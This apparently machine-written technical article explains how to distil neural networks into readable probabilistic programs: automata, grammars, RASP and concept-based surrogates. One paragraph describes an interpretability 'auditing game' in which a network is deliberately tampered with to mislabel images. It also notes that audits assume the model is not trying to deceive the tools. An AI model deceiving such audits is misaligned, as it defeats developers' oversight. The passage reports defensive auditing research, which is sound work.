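# Distilling neural networks into interpretable probabilistic programs over human-readable concepts

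## What is being distilled, and into what

Distilling a neural network into an interpretable probabilistic program means finding a readable program that behaves like the trained network. The program makes random choices, each with a stated probability, and its variables stand for things people have words for, such as the grammatical number of a noun or the age of a loan applicant. Such a program is usually called a surrogate. It can be an automaton, a grammar, a set of rules or an ordinary program, and it can replace the whole network or only one part of it. Most published successes concern small networks or single components of larger ones.

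### Networks, programs and grammars

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training. Given an input, a classifying network computes a score for each possible answer. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat picture for which a network might return 0.72 for "cat", 0.20 for "fox", 0.06 for "dog" and 0.02 for "rabbit". A network that produces text computes probabilities for each next word, and the product of the probabilities of the words in a string is the probability of the whole string. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words. Anyone can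 compare a program's probabilities with the network's, number by number, without examining the weights.

A probabilistic program also defines a distribution, in code that a person can read. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) adopts the standard description of it as an ordinary program that can also draw values at random and condition on observations. Conditioning means keeping only the runs in which some variable took its observed value. *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (2026) pictures a probabilistic program as a compact bundle of deterministic programs, one for each combination of random outcomes, so a program with two yes-or-no draws represents four deterministic programs.

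A probabilistic grammar is more restricted. It consists of rewriting rules, each with a probability, and it generates a string by starting from one symbol and expanding symbols until only words remain. The probabilities of the rules for each symbol add up to one. The probability of a derivation is the product of the probabilities of the rules it uses, and the probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of its derivations. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* notes that strings the grammar cannot generate have probability zero.

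A concept here is a variable in the surrogate that should correspond to something a person can name and recognise. In *Towards a universal language of concepts*, a survey of cognitive models that represent concepts as programs, Parab (2026) explains why names are useful. Once counting and the "plus" operation are inside a function called addition, other parts of the program can use the function without unpacking it. But a name doesn't guarantee the right correspondence, because no programming language prevents a variable called `singular` from tracking something else. Even a correct name may bring less understanding than it seems to.

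### A toy example

Suppose that a very small network produces two-word sentences and assigns probabilities to four of them: "cat runs" 0.57, "cat run" 0.03, "dogs run" 0.38 and "dogs runs" 0.02. It mostly gets the agreement between subject and verb right and sometimes slips. The following program draws a number first and then a verb that usually agrees with it:

```
number  = draw(singular: 0.6, plural: 0.4)
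subject = "cat" if number is singular, otherwise "dogs"
agrees  = draw(yes: 0.95, no: 0.05)
verb    = the form that fits number if agrees is yes,
          otherwise the other form
print subject, verb
```

The probability of "cat runs" is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, that of "dogs runs" is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, and the probabilities of the other two sentences are also correct. A grammar can express the same distribution. Its start symbol expands to a singular sentence with probability 0.6 and to a plural one with probability 0.4, and in each case the verb symbol expands to the agreeing form with probability 0.95.

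A program could draw the subject and verb independently, picking "cat" with probability 0.6 and "runs" with probability 0.59, the network's own overall rates for those words.

| Sentence | Network | Program with number | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat runs | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.354 |
| cat run | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.246 |
| dogs run | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.164 |
| dogs runs | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.236 |

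Each word on its own has the right frequency, yet "dogs runs" turns up almost twelve times too often. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence condenses such disagreement into one number. Write P for the network's probabilities and Q for the surrogate's. For every output x, take the logarithm of the ratio P(x)/Q(x), weight it by P(x), and add up:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

For the program with number, every ratio is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and so is the sum. For the independent draws, the four terms, in the order of the table, are 0.2715, −0.0631, 0.3193 and −0.0494, which add up to 0.478 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Since e to the power 0.478 is about 1.61, the network gives the sentences it produces a probability about 1.61 times as high as the surrogate does, on a geometric average. The rates 0.6 and 0.59 are already the best that a program with independent draws can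 use, so the 0.478 nats come entirely from leaving out grammatical number.

The measure is asymmetric, and exchanging P and Q gives 0.794 nats for the same two distributions. It is also infinite if the program assigns zero probability to something the network produces. For example, a grammar in which the verb always agrees with its subject assigns zero probability to "cat run", which the network produces 3 times in 100. That grammar still predicts the network's most probable verb after each subject, which is one reason researchers also use other measures of agreement.

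A divergence of zero doesn't determine which program to prefer, because several programs can achieve it. One is a table of the four sentences with their probabilities, which contains no concepts. Another draws the verb first, choosing "runs" with probability 0.59, and then picks "cat" with probability 0.966 after "runs" and "dogs" with probability 0.927 after "run". The surrogate's concept factorisation is the choice of which concepts it uses and how they combine. With only four sentences this choice seems a matter of taste, but with a larger vocabulary it greatly affects the program's size. For a hundred subjects and a hundred verb forms, the table would need ten thousand entries, while a program built on grammatical number would need a frequency for each word and one rule of agreement.

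The readable form also lets a person use the program to answer questions nobody planned for. Suppose somebody hears only the word "runs" and wants to know whether the subject was singular. Executions of the program that end in "runs" have a total probability of 0.59, and those that also have a singular subject have a total of 0.57, so the subject was singular with probability 0.966. *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) uses programs in the language Church in this way to infer which player is strongest from the results of a few tug-of-war matches. The inference procedure is simple: run the program many times and discard every execution that contradicts the evidence. A language model wrote these programs by translating from English, so they are not distilled networks, but a surrogate can answer the same kind of question.

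### Two neighbouring tasks

In ordinary distillation the result is another neural network, usually a smaller one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Their large network, with two hidden layers of 1,200 units, made 67 errors on a test of handwritten digit recognition. A smaller network with 800 units per layer made 146 errors after normal training, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. The researchers had flattened these probabilities by dividing the network's scores by a constant.

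The gain comes from the probabilities of wrong answers. A network may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times its chance of being a carrot, and the ratio shows how the network generalises. Hinton and colleagues also removed every 3 from the images used to train the small network. After they corrected one output bias, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

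The small network is as hard to read as the large one, but the argument for distillation doesn't require the student to be a network. Hinton and colleagues proposed thinking of a model's knowledge as a learned mapping from inputs to outputs, separate from the weights that carry it out, and a very different kind of model can carry out the same mapping. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) used a trained network to train a decision tree that imitates it. The tree performs somewhat worse, but people can follow its decisions. In *Distilling Interpretable Models into Human-Readable Code*, Ravina, Sterling and colleagues (2021) distilled a model into source code, though they had an easier starting point because their teacher was already interpretable. They replaced its numerical curves with short piecewise-linear ones.

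Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe the common aim of such work as choosing, from a class of readable models, the surrogate g that minimises L(g, h) + λR(g), where h is the teacher. The first term measures disagreement with the teacher, the second measures complexity, and λ sets how heavily complexity is penalised. In the toy example, L could be the KL divergence and R the number of random draws.

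The other neighbouring task is to train an interpretable model directly on the data, so that it describes the world rather than the network. Suppose verbs agree 99 times in 100 in the toy network's training text. A program fitted to that text should contain 0.99. A surrogate for the network should contain 0.95, because the network makes more agreement errors than the text contains and a faithful copy has to reproduce them.

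In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) did both tasks side by side. They took risk scores that were proprietary or hidden in their workings, and trained one transparent model to imitate each score and another of the same type to predict the actual outcomes. One was a Chicago Police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. The published data had 16 features, and the police said the score used eight of them. The imitating model gave weight only to those eight, and none to the others, which included race and sex. The model trained on outcomes did give weight to the unused features, so although it was a readable model of shootings, it would have been wrong as a description of the police score. With COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, the imitating model assigned low risk to people aged 18 and 19, whereas risk in the outcome data was highest at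 about that age. Tan and colleagues caution that such gaps can arise from sparse data or missing features as well as from the score itself. The results are also not specifically about neural networks, since the researchers did not know what type of model COMPAS was.

Vidal and Ferry report an objection to distillation from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who holds that people should use inherently interpretable models wherever they can, and that an approximate surrogate adds another layer of opacity and possible error. The objection is persuasive where a readable model predicts as well as the network, but much weaker where the network predicts better, or where it is already in use and people need to understand that particular network.

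### What people want a surrogate for

One purpose is auditing. Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, ranked it first among the benefits of looking inside networks, according to Evan Hubinger's post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019). Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's views. Developers would inspect what a model had learnt before deploying it, and start again if they found something dangerous. Olah's team tested its tools with an "auditing game". One researcher tampers with a network, for instance so that it labels pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles, and another has to find the change using interpretability tools alone, without looking at the errors. Hubinger limits the hope for auditing to cases in which the model is not actively trying to deceive the tools.

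A surrogate can also predict what the network will do on inputs that nobody has tried. Vidal and Ferry write that a user can reason with a good surrogate directly instead of querying the original. If the toy network treats "birds" as a plural, the program with the number concept predicts "birds run" with probability 0.95 given that subject. If the prediction fails, the concept was wrong or too narrow. Surrogates also have practical advantages. *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries* (2024) mentions that probabilistic automata (machines that step between a finite number of states) take little compute to run and that an expert can draw and read them. Ravina and colleagues wanted code that engineers could review, edit by hand and deploy in the model's place.

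Finally, people may want to learn what the network has learnt without letting it act. Olah calls this "microscope AI". Developers train a model to predict a body of data, study its insides, and use what they find to inform decisions. Hubinger gives the example of Google Translate, where a microscope would give users the linguistic knowledge implicit in the system instead of translations. Olah thought such systems were unlikely to compete with agents that act in the world, and placed most of his hopes elsewhere.

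These purposes call for different programs. An auditor cares about the 0.02 probability of "dogs runs", since audits look for rare misbehaviour. A linguist using the same network to study language might prefer a program that leaves out such errors and states the agreement rule cleanly.

### Reverse compilation

Olah's ideal result resembles reverse compilation. A compiler turns human-readable source code into machine instructions that people mostly cannot read, and the task here is to turn a network's weights into human-readable code. In Hubinger's account, the code might be as large as the Linux kernel but would still be faithful to the network and understandable to people. Olah was optimistic because networks seem to learn meaningful features, so someone willing to put in enough effort, even inspecting every neuron, could work through them all. He distinguished this approach from most interpretability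 research, which approximates what a network does in particular cases.

The analogy with decompilation has a weak point. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah observes that ordinary software goes from a design to source code to a compiled binary, whereas training produces the weights directly from an objective, with nothing like source code in between. Someone who decompiles a commercial program knows that a readable original once existed, but a short program over familiar concepts may or may not exist for a trained network. If the distilled code were as large as an operating system, it would also need named parts with limited connections, which engineers rely on to find their way around code that nobody reads from end to end.

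The first step is to choose the form of the surrogate, which can be an automaton, a grammar, a rule set or a general program. The second is to choose the concepts, which in the toy example meant deciding that number should be a variable. The third is to recover the program's structure and probabilities (0.6 and 0.95 in the example) by querying the network, searching through candidate programs or translating the network's weights. The fourth is to test whether the program is faithful to the network on inputs not used in the extraction, and then whether people can use the program to predict what the network will do. The last step is to repeat all of this on a larger network.

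## Choosing the form of the program

An automaton, a grammar and an ordinary program can all describe the toy network with two-word sentences in a few lines, so we don't need to choose carefully between them. For longer strings, the forms differ in which patterns they can express, which questions we can answer exactly with them, and how large they grow. Their size often determines whether a person can read them.

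### Automata and hidden Markov models

A probabilistic finite-state automaton (PFSA) generates a string by moving between finitely many states. *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Nowak, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition in which each state q has a probability λ(q) of being the start and a probability ρ(q) of stopping there. Each transition has a probability, emits a symbol and leads to a next state. The values of λ sum to one across all states, and for each state q, ρ(q) and the probabilities of all outgoing transitions also sum to one. As with the derivations of a grammar, probabilities multiply along a path and add up over all paths that emit the same string.

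The automaton is deterministic if it has one starting state and each state has at most one transition per symbol, so the string determines the path. This restriction limits which distributions the automaton can represent. Suppose an automaton emits an a and moves, with equal probability, to a state "long" or a state "short". In "long" it emits a b with probability 0.9 and otherwise stops, while in "short" both probabilities are 0.5. After the a, the next symbol is a b with probability 0.7. This probability rises to 0.757 after one b and 0.806 after two, because a longer run makes it more likely that the automaton is in "long". It keeps rising toward 0.9 without reaching it, so a deterministic automaton would need infinitely many states, one for each value. *Lower Bounds on the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Language Models* (2024) uses strings of this shape to show that some PFSAs have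 no deterministic equivalent. When an equivalent exists, it can have exponentially more states, according to *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*.

Deterministic automata have an advantage for readers, though. The smallest one for a given distribution is unique up to the names of its states, as *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?* (2024) notes, so two people who both find it will get the same diagram.

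A hidden Markov model consists of starting probabilities, a table of transition probabilities between hidden states, and a table of probabilities for the symbols each state emits. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) cites a construction that converts a hidden Markov model into a probabilistic finite-state automaton (PFSA), or the reverse, in polynomial time. The two forms therefore express the same distributions and differ only in layout. The Markov model is easier to read when its states have natural names, such as parts of speech.

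Both fail on the pattern aⁿbⁿ, which is any number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The state after the last a has to record n, and a finite set of states cannot record unboundedly many numbers. In exchange, the exact probability of a string is quick to compute. *Symbolic Feedforward Networks for Probabilistic Finite Automata* (Dhayalkar, 2025) writes the transitions for each symbol as a matrix, so processing a string takes one vector–matrix product per symbol. Its automata accept strings instead of generating them, but the arithmetic is the same. With K states, each product takes about K² multiplications, while a deterministic automaton needs only one lookup per symbol. Finding the most probable string is also easy for a deterministic automaton, but NP-hard in general.

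Automata are hard to read because their states have no parts. An automaton that tracks ten independent yes-or-no concepts needs 1,024 states, and no state represents a single concept.

### Grammars

The grammar for the toy network was context-free, meaning that each rule rewrites a single symbol regardless of its neighbors. With S as the start symbol, two such rules are enough to generate the pattern aⁿbⁿ, which finite automata cannot capture. The rules are S → a S b with probability 0.4 and S → a b with probability 0.6, so the string aⁿbⁿ has probability 0.6 × 0.4ⁿ⁻¹. Context-free rules cannot capture the pattern aⁿbⁿcⁿ, because they can match symbols in nested pairs but not in threes.

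The standard algorithm finds the exact probability of a string by computing how likely each symbol is to produce each stretch of the string, starting with the shortest. The time grows with the cube of the length, so a sentence twice as long takes eight times as long to process.

A grammar can be worth using despite this drawback, even if the original network is finite-state. For strings with two kinds of bracket nested at most ten deep, an automaton needs a state for every possible sequence of unclosed brackets, 2,047 in total. A grammar needs only three rules and covers any depth. It will disagree with the network on strings nested deeper than the network can handle, but it is still the better description if those strings are rare.

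Grammars become hard to read when one string has many derivations, because then no single tree accounts for its probability. The number of symbols also multiplies with each grammatical distinction. The toy grammar needed separate sentence symbols for singular and plural, and distinguishing three persons and two tenses as well would require twelve.

### RASP programs

Today's language models are mostly transformers. At each position in a text, a part called an attention head scores the available positions and takes a weighted average of the information stored there. RASP is a programming language built from operations of this kind, and it has several dialects. In Boolean RASP (B-RASP), every variable is true or false at each position, and an attention operation fetches a value from the leftmost or rightmost position that meets a condition. Counting RASP (C-RASP) replaces fetching with counting.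 As Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) explain in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, its only way to move information between positions is the operation C(i) := #[j ≤ i : B(j)], the number of positions up to i at which B is true. This C-RASP program recognises balanced brackets:

```
opens(i)    = #[j ≤ i : symbol j is "("]
closes(i)   = #[j ≤ i : symbol j is ")"]
too_many(i) = closes(i) > opens(i)
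errors(i)   = #[j ≤ i : too_many(j)]
balanced(i) = errors(i) = 0 and opens(i) = closes(i)
```

The program's answer is the value of its last line at the last position. The string "())(" has two opening and two closing brackets, but the program rejects it because the first three symbols contain two closing brackets and only one opening bracket.

No C-RASP program can check whether the number of a's is even (parity), or whether two kinds of bracket are correctly matched when nesting is unlimited. According to *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025), C-RASP can compare counts only linearly, so a program can test whether there are as many a's as b's but not whether the square of one count exceeds the other.

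Neither dialect makes random choices, so a surrogate for a language model needs a last step that turns the variables into probabilities, such as a table with one next-symbol distribution for each combination of final true-or-false values. Theorems about accepting and rejecting strings don't necessarily hold once this step is added. *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) shows that forms with equal power as recognisers can differ in power when they assign probabilities.

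Running such a program on one string is fast, taking about one pass per counting operation, but answering questions about all possible strings can be much harder. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) use B-RASP to prove that checking whether a transformer accepts at least one string is EXPSPACE-complete, which makes it intractable in the worst case. Their transformers use "hard" attention, where each head picks exactly one position. People find such programs hard to read because they must follow a long chain of intermediate variables, each of which makes sense only in terms of earlier ones.

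### General probabilistic programs

Church, a descendant of Lisp, and Pyro, which is built on Python, allow random draws inside ordinary code with recursion and data structures. The probability of an execution is again the product of the probabilities of its draws, and the probability of an output is the sum over all executions that print it. Such a language can express every distribution that a computer can sample from. For aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the program draws n and prints n copies of each letter in order. The only patterns it cannot express are those that no computer can generate, such as the source code of all programs that run forever and of no others.

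Computing exact answers from a probabilistic program is often infeasible. A program with 30 yes-or-no draws has more than a billion executions to add up, and one with unbounded loops may have no exact method. Sampling gives estimates, but halving the error takes four times as many runs, and conditioning on an event with probability 0.001 discards about 999 of every 1,000 runs. *TERPRET* (Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues, 2016), a language for inferring programs from examples, restricts variables to finite sets and fixes loop limits in advance so that exact constraint solvers can work on the same code as approximate methods.

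A general program can give each concept its own variable, which no automaton can do, but it isn't necessarily readable. For example, a Python function that contains all of a network's weights and draws once at random from its output probabilities is a probabilistic program that is perfectly faithful to the network and just as opaque. General programs therefore need an explicit penalty on complexity to keep the code short, more than any other form does.

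### Which networks match which forms

A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates a vector of numbers, its hidden state. A real computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so the vector has finitely many possible values, and each can serve as a state of an automaton. *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* (2023) proves that simple recurrent language models define exactly the same distributions as deterministic probabilistic finite-state automata. The automaton may be enormous. According to Bergsträßer and colleagues, the direct construction has 2^(kD) states for D numbers of k bits each, which is about 10²⁴ states for ten 8-bit numbers.

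Such a network cannot reproduce the "long" and "short" automaton, because its hidden state depends only on the symbols so far and not on a hidden random choice. Chain of thought makes this possible. Nowak and colleagues treat it as extra symbols that the network writes and a simple procedure later deletes. In the example, the network would randomly pick "long" or "short", write the word down, and read it back at each step to choose between 0.9 and 0.5. With chain of thought, fixed-precision recurrent networks can match every PFSA and nothing beyond them. Nowak and colleagues proved that fixed-precision transformers with chain of thought can also match every PFSA, but they did not prove the converse. With unbounded precision, both kinds of network can match probabilistic Turing machines, but the paper calls that assumption unrealistic and does not claim that training would find such solutions.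 A surrogate that models only the final answers of a reasoning model should therefore be allowed hidden random choices.

Transformers that answer in a single pass are weaker. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that a two-variable logic that can refer only to earlier positions can simulate all of them at fixed precision. According to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), a fragment of C-RASP with only positive coefficients has the same power as fixed-precision transformers. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) reports that the power of full C-RASP lies between that of finite-precision and infinite-precision transformers.

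Altabaa and colleagues compared the predictions of seven theories with the performance of small transformers trained from scratch. C-RASP did best, correctly predicting success or failure on 16 of 19 tasks at the lengths used in training, and on 13 of 16 when the test strings were up to eight times longer. Its clearest miss was a lookup task, which requires finding the previous occurrence of the current symbol and returning whatever followed it. C-RASP cannot express this task, yet small transformers learned it and generalised to longer strings. They also constructed a family of lookup tasks, indexed by m, for which a single attention head needs a width proportional to m, while a C-RASP program needs a size of order 2ᵐ/m, which exceeds 52,000 at m = 20.

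Automata are even worse as descriptions of transformers, because the smallest equivalent automaton can be doubly exponentially larger than the transformer. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove this with transformers that count up to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, which is more than four billion for N = 5. They designed these transformers by hand to be extreme, and a trained transformer may do something much simpler.

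### Why exact translation is not the goal

Translating a network exactly gives disappointing results, as feedforward networks with ReLU units show. These units pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, so for any fixed set of units that are on, the network is a linear formula. A decision tree that checks whether each unit is on, one after another, and has a linear formula at each leaf therefore computes the same function. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves this for every feedforward ReLU network.

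The tree is informative for a tiny network. In *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, Aytekin (2022) trained a network with four hidden leaky ReLU units to compute y = x² between −2.5 and 2.5. Its tree has 16 leaves, of which 5 remain after contradictory branches are removed. The tree shows that the network did not learn the symmetry of the problem and that it extends a straight line beyond the last boundary on each side, so at x = −10 it would return about 33 instead of 100. But Aytekin points out that a first layer of 64 units means at least 2⁶⁴ branches. Even deciding whether a network has more than a given number of linear pieces is NP-hard, according to *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025).

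Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, avoid most of the explosion by building only the branches that training data reach. They extrapolate from tests on small tabular datasets that 10,000 hidden neurons would take 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory, compared with more than 10²³ gigabytes for an earlier exact algorithm. However, data points that produce a new pattern of active units need new branches. Each node also tests a weighted sum of many input features, so the researchers do not expect people to read the trees directly. They instead condense the trees into importance scores for the features.

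Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) give an example of how an exact translation can obscure what a network does. They compare two networks, each with two inputs and three hidden ReLU units. One computes max(x₁, x₂) exactly. The other has untidy weights and returns 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). Its exact translation contains formulas such as 0.9972x₂ − 0.0048x₁ + 0.07, which holds when x₂ is the larger of two positive inputs. "Roughly the maximum" is a far better explanation, and its error on those three inputs is at most 0.21. The error is larger for some other inputs, such as (10, 0), where the network returns 10.85. A useful surrogate would state the short rule and the region where it fails.

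### Matching the form to the network

| Form | Pattern it cannot express | Cost of the exact probability of a string | Natural use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic PFSA | aⁿbⁿ | one lookup per symbol | small recurrent networks with few symbols |
| General PFSA or hidden Markov model | aⁿbⁿ | about K² steps per symbol, for K states | behaviour that depends on an unseen choice |
| Probabilistic context-free grammar | aⁿbⁿcⁿ | grows with the cube of the length | networks trained on nested text or code |
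| C-RASP with an output table | even number of a's | one pass per counting operation | small transformers that count and compare |
| General probabilistic program | only uncomputable patterns | may require adding up every execution | tasks with several known, interacting concepts |

For a small recurrent network, a deterministic automaton is the sensible first attempt, because an exact one exists and algorithms can learn it by querying the network. For a small transformer, a RASP dialect is closer to the network's computation. If the task involves lookups, the dialect must allow attention that depends on content. D-RASP, a dialect designed for translating weights into code, allows this. For a large language model, choosing a form for one component at a time is more realistic.

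The right form depends on the program's purpose as much as on the network's architecture. An auditor who needs the probability of a rare output should prefer an automaton or a grammar, because these allow that probability to be computed exactly. Someone who wants to know which concepts the network uses will usually learn more from a program with a variable for each concept, even if its probabilities are estimates.

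An error that stays flat as the surrogate grows is a sign that the form is wrong. Suppose the network performs the lookup task over ten symbols. An automaton would have to record which symbol, if any, last followed each of the ten, and there are 11¹⁰ (about 26 billion) possible records. Growing the automaton from a hundred states to a thousand therefore hardly changes the error, whereas a program with a lookup table needs only a few lines. Too few queries to the network can also keep the error flat, so it is worth collecting more before abandoning the form. If the error then falls steadily as the surrogate grows, the form may be adequate, and the remaining decision is how large a surrogate a reader can tolerate.

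## Choosing the concepts

Grammatical number was an obvious variable for the toy network, which has only four sentences and follows a rule that English speakers know. The right concepts are not obvious for a network that grades x-rays or continues arbitrary text. Candidates can come from people, the network's own activations, a language model, or recurring fragments of code.

### Sources of concepts

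The simplest source of concepts is a list that people fix in advance. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave one layer of medium-sized image networks exactly one unit per concept. They trained each unit to match human annotations and made the final answer depend on those units alone. For knee x-rays, they used ten variables that radiologists record, such as bone spurs. The typical error in the arthritis grade was 0.418, compared with 0.441 for a network without the bottleneck. For photographs of 200 bird species, they used 112 attributes such as wing colour. The best version misclassified 19.9% of the photographs, compared with 17.5% for a network without the bottleneck. A doctor who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that concept, and the network then recomputes the grade.

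These models learn their concepts during training, so they are not surrogates for an existing network. A post-hoc concept bottleneck is closer to a surrogate because it freezes the original network and learns only a projection from its activations to concept scores and a simple classifier that predicts the answer from those scores.

A sparse autoencoder does not need a predefined list of concepts. It approximates each activation vector x as Dz + b, where the columns of D are directions, b is a constant vector and z has only a few non-zero entries. The common TopK version keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of z is a feature, which a person or a language model names by reading passages on which it is active and writing a description. The features are learned before they are named, whereas a concept bottleneck starts with named concepts.

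A language model can also propose the list of concepts. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk et al., 2026) examines a kind of post-hoc bottleneck in which GPT-3 supplies the concepts. CLIP, a network that scores how well a text fits an image, then labels the training images with them. This requires no human annotation, but nobody checks the labels.

In library learning, the concepts are reusable functions. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2020, searches for short programs that solve a set of tasks, turns useful fragments that the solutions share into functions, and searches again with the larger language. If a twelve-symbol fragment occurs in five solutions, it takes up 60 symbols. Making it a function reduces this to 18, with twelve for the definition, one for the name and five for the calls. On list-processing tasks, DreamCoder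 made a function for the largest element and built on it to make one for the nth largest, which makes sorting a short program. To distil a network, one would use its inputs and outputs as the tasks. A person still has to work out what each function means, and the result depends on the starting language. Parab treats it as an open question which concepts should be built in and which learned.

### Criteria for a good set

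Completeness is the share of the network's behaviour that a program over the chosen concepts can account for. In the toy example, adding the concept *number* removes the entire divergence of 0.478 nats. For real data, researchers can train a flexible classifier on the true concept values and measure its accuracy. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) did this with the bird photographs in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. Their best classifier named the right species 37.5% of the time from annotations of the 112 attributes in each image, while the reported accuracy of widely used concept models is more than 70%. The annotations are noisy, with one worker per image, so 37.5% is not a strict ceiling, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the models use information besides the attributes.

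Sparsity means that only a few concepts apply to any one input, so a reader can follow a single case. Independence means that a reader can understand one concept without studying the others. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) calls a version of this independent additivity, meaning that the explanation of several active features should be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. A dictionary of 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs, far too many for anyone to check for interactions. Stability means that a second run of the same procedure finds the same concepts.

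### What a concept costs and saves

Total description length puts most of these considerations on one scale. It adds the information needed to state the program to the information needed to specify whatever the program fails to predict. A common way to measure the information in a program is to give the program a prior probability, with shorter expressions more probable, and take the negative logarithm.

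Suppose that stating the number concept takes 20 nats, equivalent to about 29 yes-or-no choices. The concept saves 0.478 nats per sentence, so it offsets those 20 nats after 42 sentences (20 / 0.478 = 41.8). Over 1,000 sentences, the net saving is 458 nats. A concept that also takes 20 nats to state but saves only 0.001 nats per sentence would need 20,000 sentences to offset them.

Anyone distilling a network can draw as many sentences from it as they like, so the number of sentences n is a choice. Dividing the extra description length by n gives the KL divergence plus the program's own description length divided by n. This is the objective L + λR that Vidal and Ferry describe, with λ = 1/n. An auditor should choose a large n, because a rule about rare misbehaviour saves little per sentence, and over too few sentences it would save less than it adds to the program's length.

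The criterion can also distinguish between programs that are equally faithful. Suppose each probability in a program takes 5 nats to encode. The program that uses grammatical number contains two probabilities (0.6 and 0.95), while the one that draws the verb first contains three, so it is 5 nats longer and predicts no better. The difference grows with the vocabulary. With a hundred subjects and a hundred verb forms, half of each singular, a full table of sentences takes about 50,000 nats. A program that uses grammatical number needs 198 probabilities and one yes-or-no label per word, which take about 1,130 nats.

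Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the idea to sparse autoencoders. If L₀ features are active out of D, and each activation takes B bits, describing one activation vector takes at most about L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits. An autoencoder for GPT-2, a small language model, has 65 active features out of 25,000. At 7 bits per activation, it takes 1,405 bits per token (a word or piece of a word), while sending all 768 activations directly takes 5,376. This comparison somewhat favors the autoencoder, which captures only 93% of the variance. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible 128-token text. Only one feature would then be active, but identifying it would take about 2,000 bits. The paper gives 13,993 because it multiplies the two bracketed terms instead of adding them. With either figure, the autoencoder's description is the shortest of the three.

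Features should be chosen to give the shortest description, not the greatest sparsity. Suppose features A and B are independent and each is active 10% of the time. An autoencoder can lower its average number of active features from 0.20 to 0.19 by instead learning three features for "A only", "B only" and "both". But this lengthens the description from 0.938 to 0.954 bits, so the split isn't justified. If A and B occur together 8% of the time, the three-feature description takes 0.685 bits instead of 0.938, which justifies a separate feature for "both". In small autoencoders for images of handwritten digits, the shortest descriptions used features that looked like pen strokes. Sparser autoencoders learned whole digits, and denser ones learned fragments.

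Minimising description length can rule out a wasteful set of concepts, but the shortest program may still use variables that nobody recognises, because description length doesn't measure whether people have a word for a variable.

### Joining rules by AND and by OR

The same concepts can be combined in different ways, and the choice affects what a surrogate predicts for new inputs. Joining two probabilistic rules by AND means multiplying the probabilities they assign to each string, then rescaling so that the total is one. Every string has to satisfy both rules. Joining them by OR means picking one of the rules at random and using it to generate the string, so each string needs to satisfy only one rule.

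The toy program uses OR because it first picks a singular or a plural grammar. An equivalent version uses AND. It draws the subject with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and the verb with equal probabilities, divides the probability of every mismatched pair by 19, and rescales. "Cat runs" starts at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and "cat run" at 0.3 / 19 = 0.0158. The four values add up to 0.526, and dividing by this total gives 0.57 and 0.03, as before.

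The two versions differ once the language grows. With ten yes-or-no distinctions, AND needs ten rules, while OR may need a separate grammar for each of the 1,024 combinations. An AND rule applies to every sentence, so all the data help to estimate it, and it makes predictions for combinations that have never occurred. An OR branch applies only in its own context, so only examples from that context help to estimate it. In the extreme case, such as the full table of ten thousand sentences, each branch contains one memorised sentence and the program can't make predictions about new ones.

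A surrogate should generalise as the network does, whether well or badly, so AND isn't always the better choice. If the network has memorised its sentences, a surrogate with an agreement rule will be wrong about the new combinations that people consult it for. Some behaviour also has a natural OR structure. For example, a bilingual model writes French or English, and very few sentences satisfy both grammars. To help decide between AND and OR, we can fit both versions with some combinations of concepts held out, then compare their probabilities on those combinations with the network's.

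The weights may not show whether a network combines two grammars with AND or OR. Networks add scores before the softmax, and adding scores multiplies probabilities, which suggests AND. But if one grammar penalises all Cyrillic letters and another penalises all Latin ones by the same amount, every letter receives one penalty. These equal penalties cancel when the softmax rescales the scores, so the sum allows either alphabet, as OR would.

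### Features that change from run to run

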